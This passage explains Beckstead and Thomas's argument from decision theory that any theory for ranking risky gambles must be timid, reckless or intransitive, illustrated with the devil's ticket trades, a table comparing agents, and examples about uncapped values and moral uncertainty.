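Beckstead and Thomas show that a better formula would not be enough to fix these repairs. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and she dies that night.

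Any theory about how to rank such gambles must therefore have one of three features:

- A timid theory sometimes refuses to accept a tiny reduction in the probability of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes.
- A reckless theory prefers an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite prize to any sure thing.
- An intransitive theory approves of every trade but doesn't conclude that the last ticket is better than the first.

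The proof takes the same steps as the story. If a theory isn't timid, some larger prize always makes up for the next small reduction in probability. A long enough series of reductions lowers the probability from 1 to any positive level. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the original sure thing, so the theory is reckless.

The table shows where agents with different repairs would stop trading.

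| Agent | Trades accepted | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in years | all 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |
| Discounts each later year by 1 per cent | 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| Utility of n/(n + 100) for n years | 5 | 100,000 | 99.5% |
| Linear, but ignores chances below 1 in 1,000 | 6,904 | 10^6,904 | 0.1% |

Capping utility makes an agent timid, and under expected utility theory an agent is timid only if its utility has an upper bound. Ignoring tiny probabilities also makes an agent timid, but only near the threshold below which it ignores them, so the last agent in the table refuses to go further only when it is almost certain to die.

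Discounting by time makes an agent timid about how long a good lasts, since at 1 per cent a year even an endless happy life is worth only 100 times as much as its first year. It doesn't limit the value of goods that arrive all at once. If utility is linear in the number of lives saved tomorrow, the agent is as reckless about them as it would be without discounting. If an agent uses separate discount rates and always measures delays from the present, its choices can also cycle over time, but its ranking at any one date is still transitive, so it hasn't taken the third option of giving up transitivity.

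Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is harder to accept than it looks. Suppose a mechanism has a 10 per cent chance of working, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. It could be redesigned so that, if it works, it has a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000 and a 1 per cent chance of saving 999. This seems clearly better. Further changes each multiply the larger number by ten and reduce the smaller number by one. After 1,000 changes, the mechanism has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and otherwise saves nobody. A theory that is timid about this reduction from 10 to 9.9 per cent must reject at least one of the changes. Yet each change adds only a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving one fewer life, and the tenfold gain is 99 times as likely.

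Recklessness can also make one good take everything. A reckless agent that prefers an infinite prize to any finite one will prefer any chance of it, however small, to every finite good. Beckstead and Thomas describe a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology and is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. It can build an excellent finite utopia or keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If it is reckless, it will probably spend nearly everything on the search, and may never be certain enough to stop. Like an agent with lexical priorities, it sacrifices all its other goods for one that it will almost certainly never get.

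The difference between a reckless agent and a moderate one may matter less in practice than in theory. If our descendants flourish, they will probably be in the best position to find infinite value, if it exists, so both agents might try to secure a good future. But the reckless agent would have strange reasons for what it does. For example, it would avoid smoking mainly to live long enough for someone to discover how to give it infinite value, and would count lung cancer itself as a minor drawback.

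Beckstead and Thomas don't favour intransitivity, but they say their argument could reasonably make someone more confident in it. A defender of expected utility can't accept intransitivity, because transitivity is one of the theory's axioms. Of the remaining options, timidity seems less damaging for an agent that wants to keep valuing many goods, since the agent can set the cap high enough to leave ordinary choices unaffected.

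### One uncapped value is enough

An agent that uses caps to avoid recklessness has to cap every value it has. Under Harsanyi's conditions, its utility is a weighted sum of the utilities of its values. If those utilities are increasing and one of them has no upper limit, the sum has no upper limit either, so one uncapped value is enough to make the agent reckless. Reducing that value's weight to a thousandth doesn't prevent this, because the mugger can promise a thousand times as much.

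Beckstead and Thomas apply this to uncertainty about what is valuable. Someone may be almost sure that value has a ceiling but give a little credence to a theory on which it doesn't. If she treats this like any other uncertainty, maximises expected utility and respects unanimity among the theories she takes seriously, her preferences must be reckless. She could avoid this by following only the theory she finds most likely, as Gustafsson and Torpman propose, but she would then ignore the other theories even when two options are equally good on her chosen theory and the same one is better on all the others.
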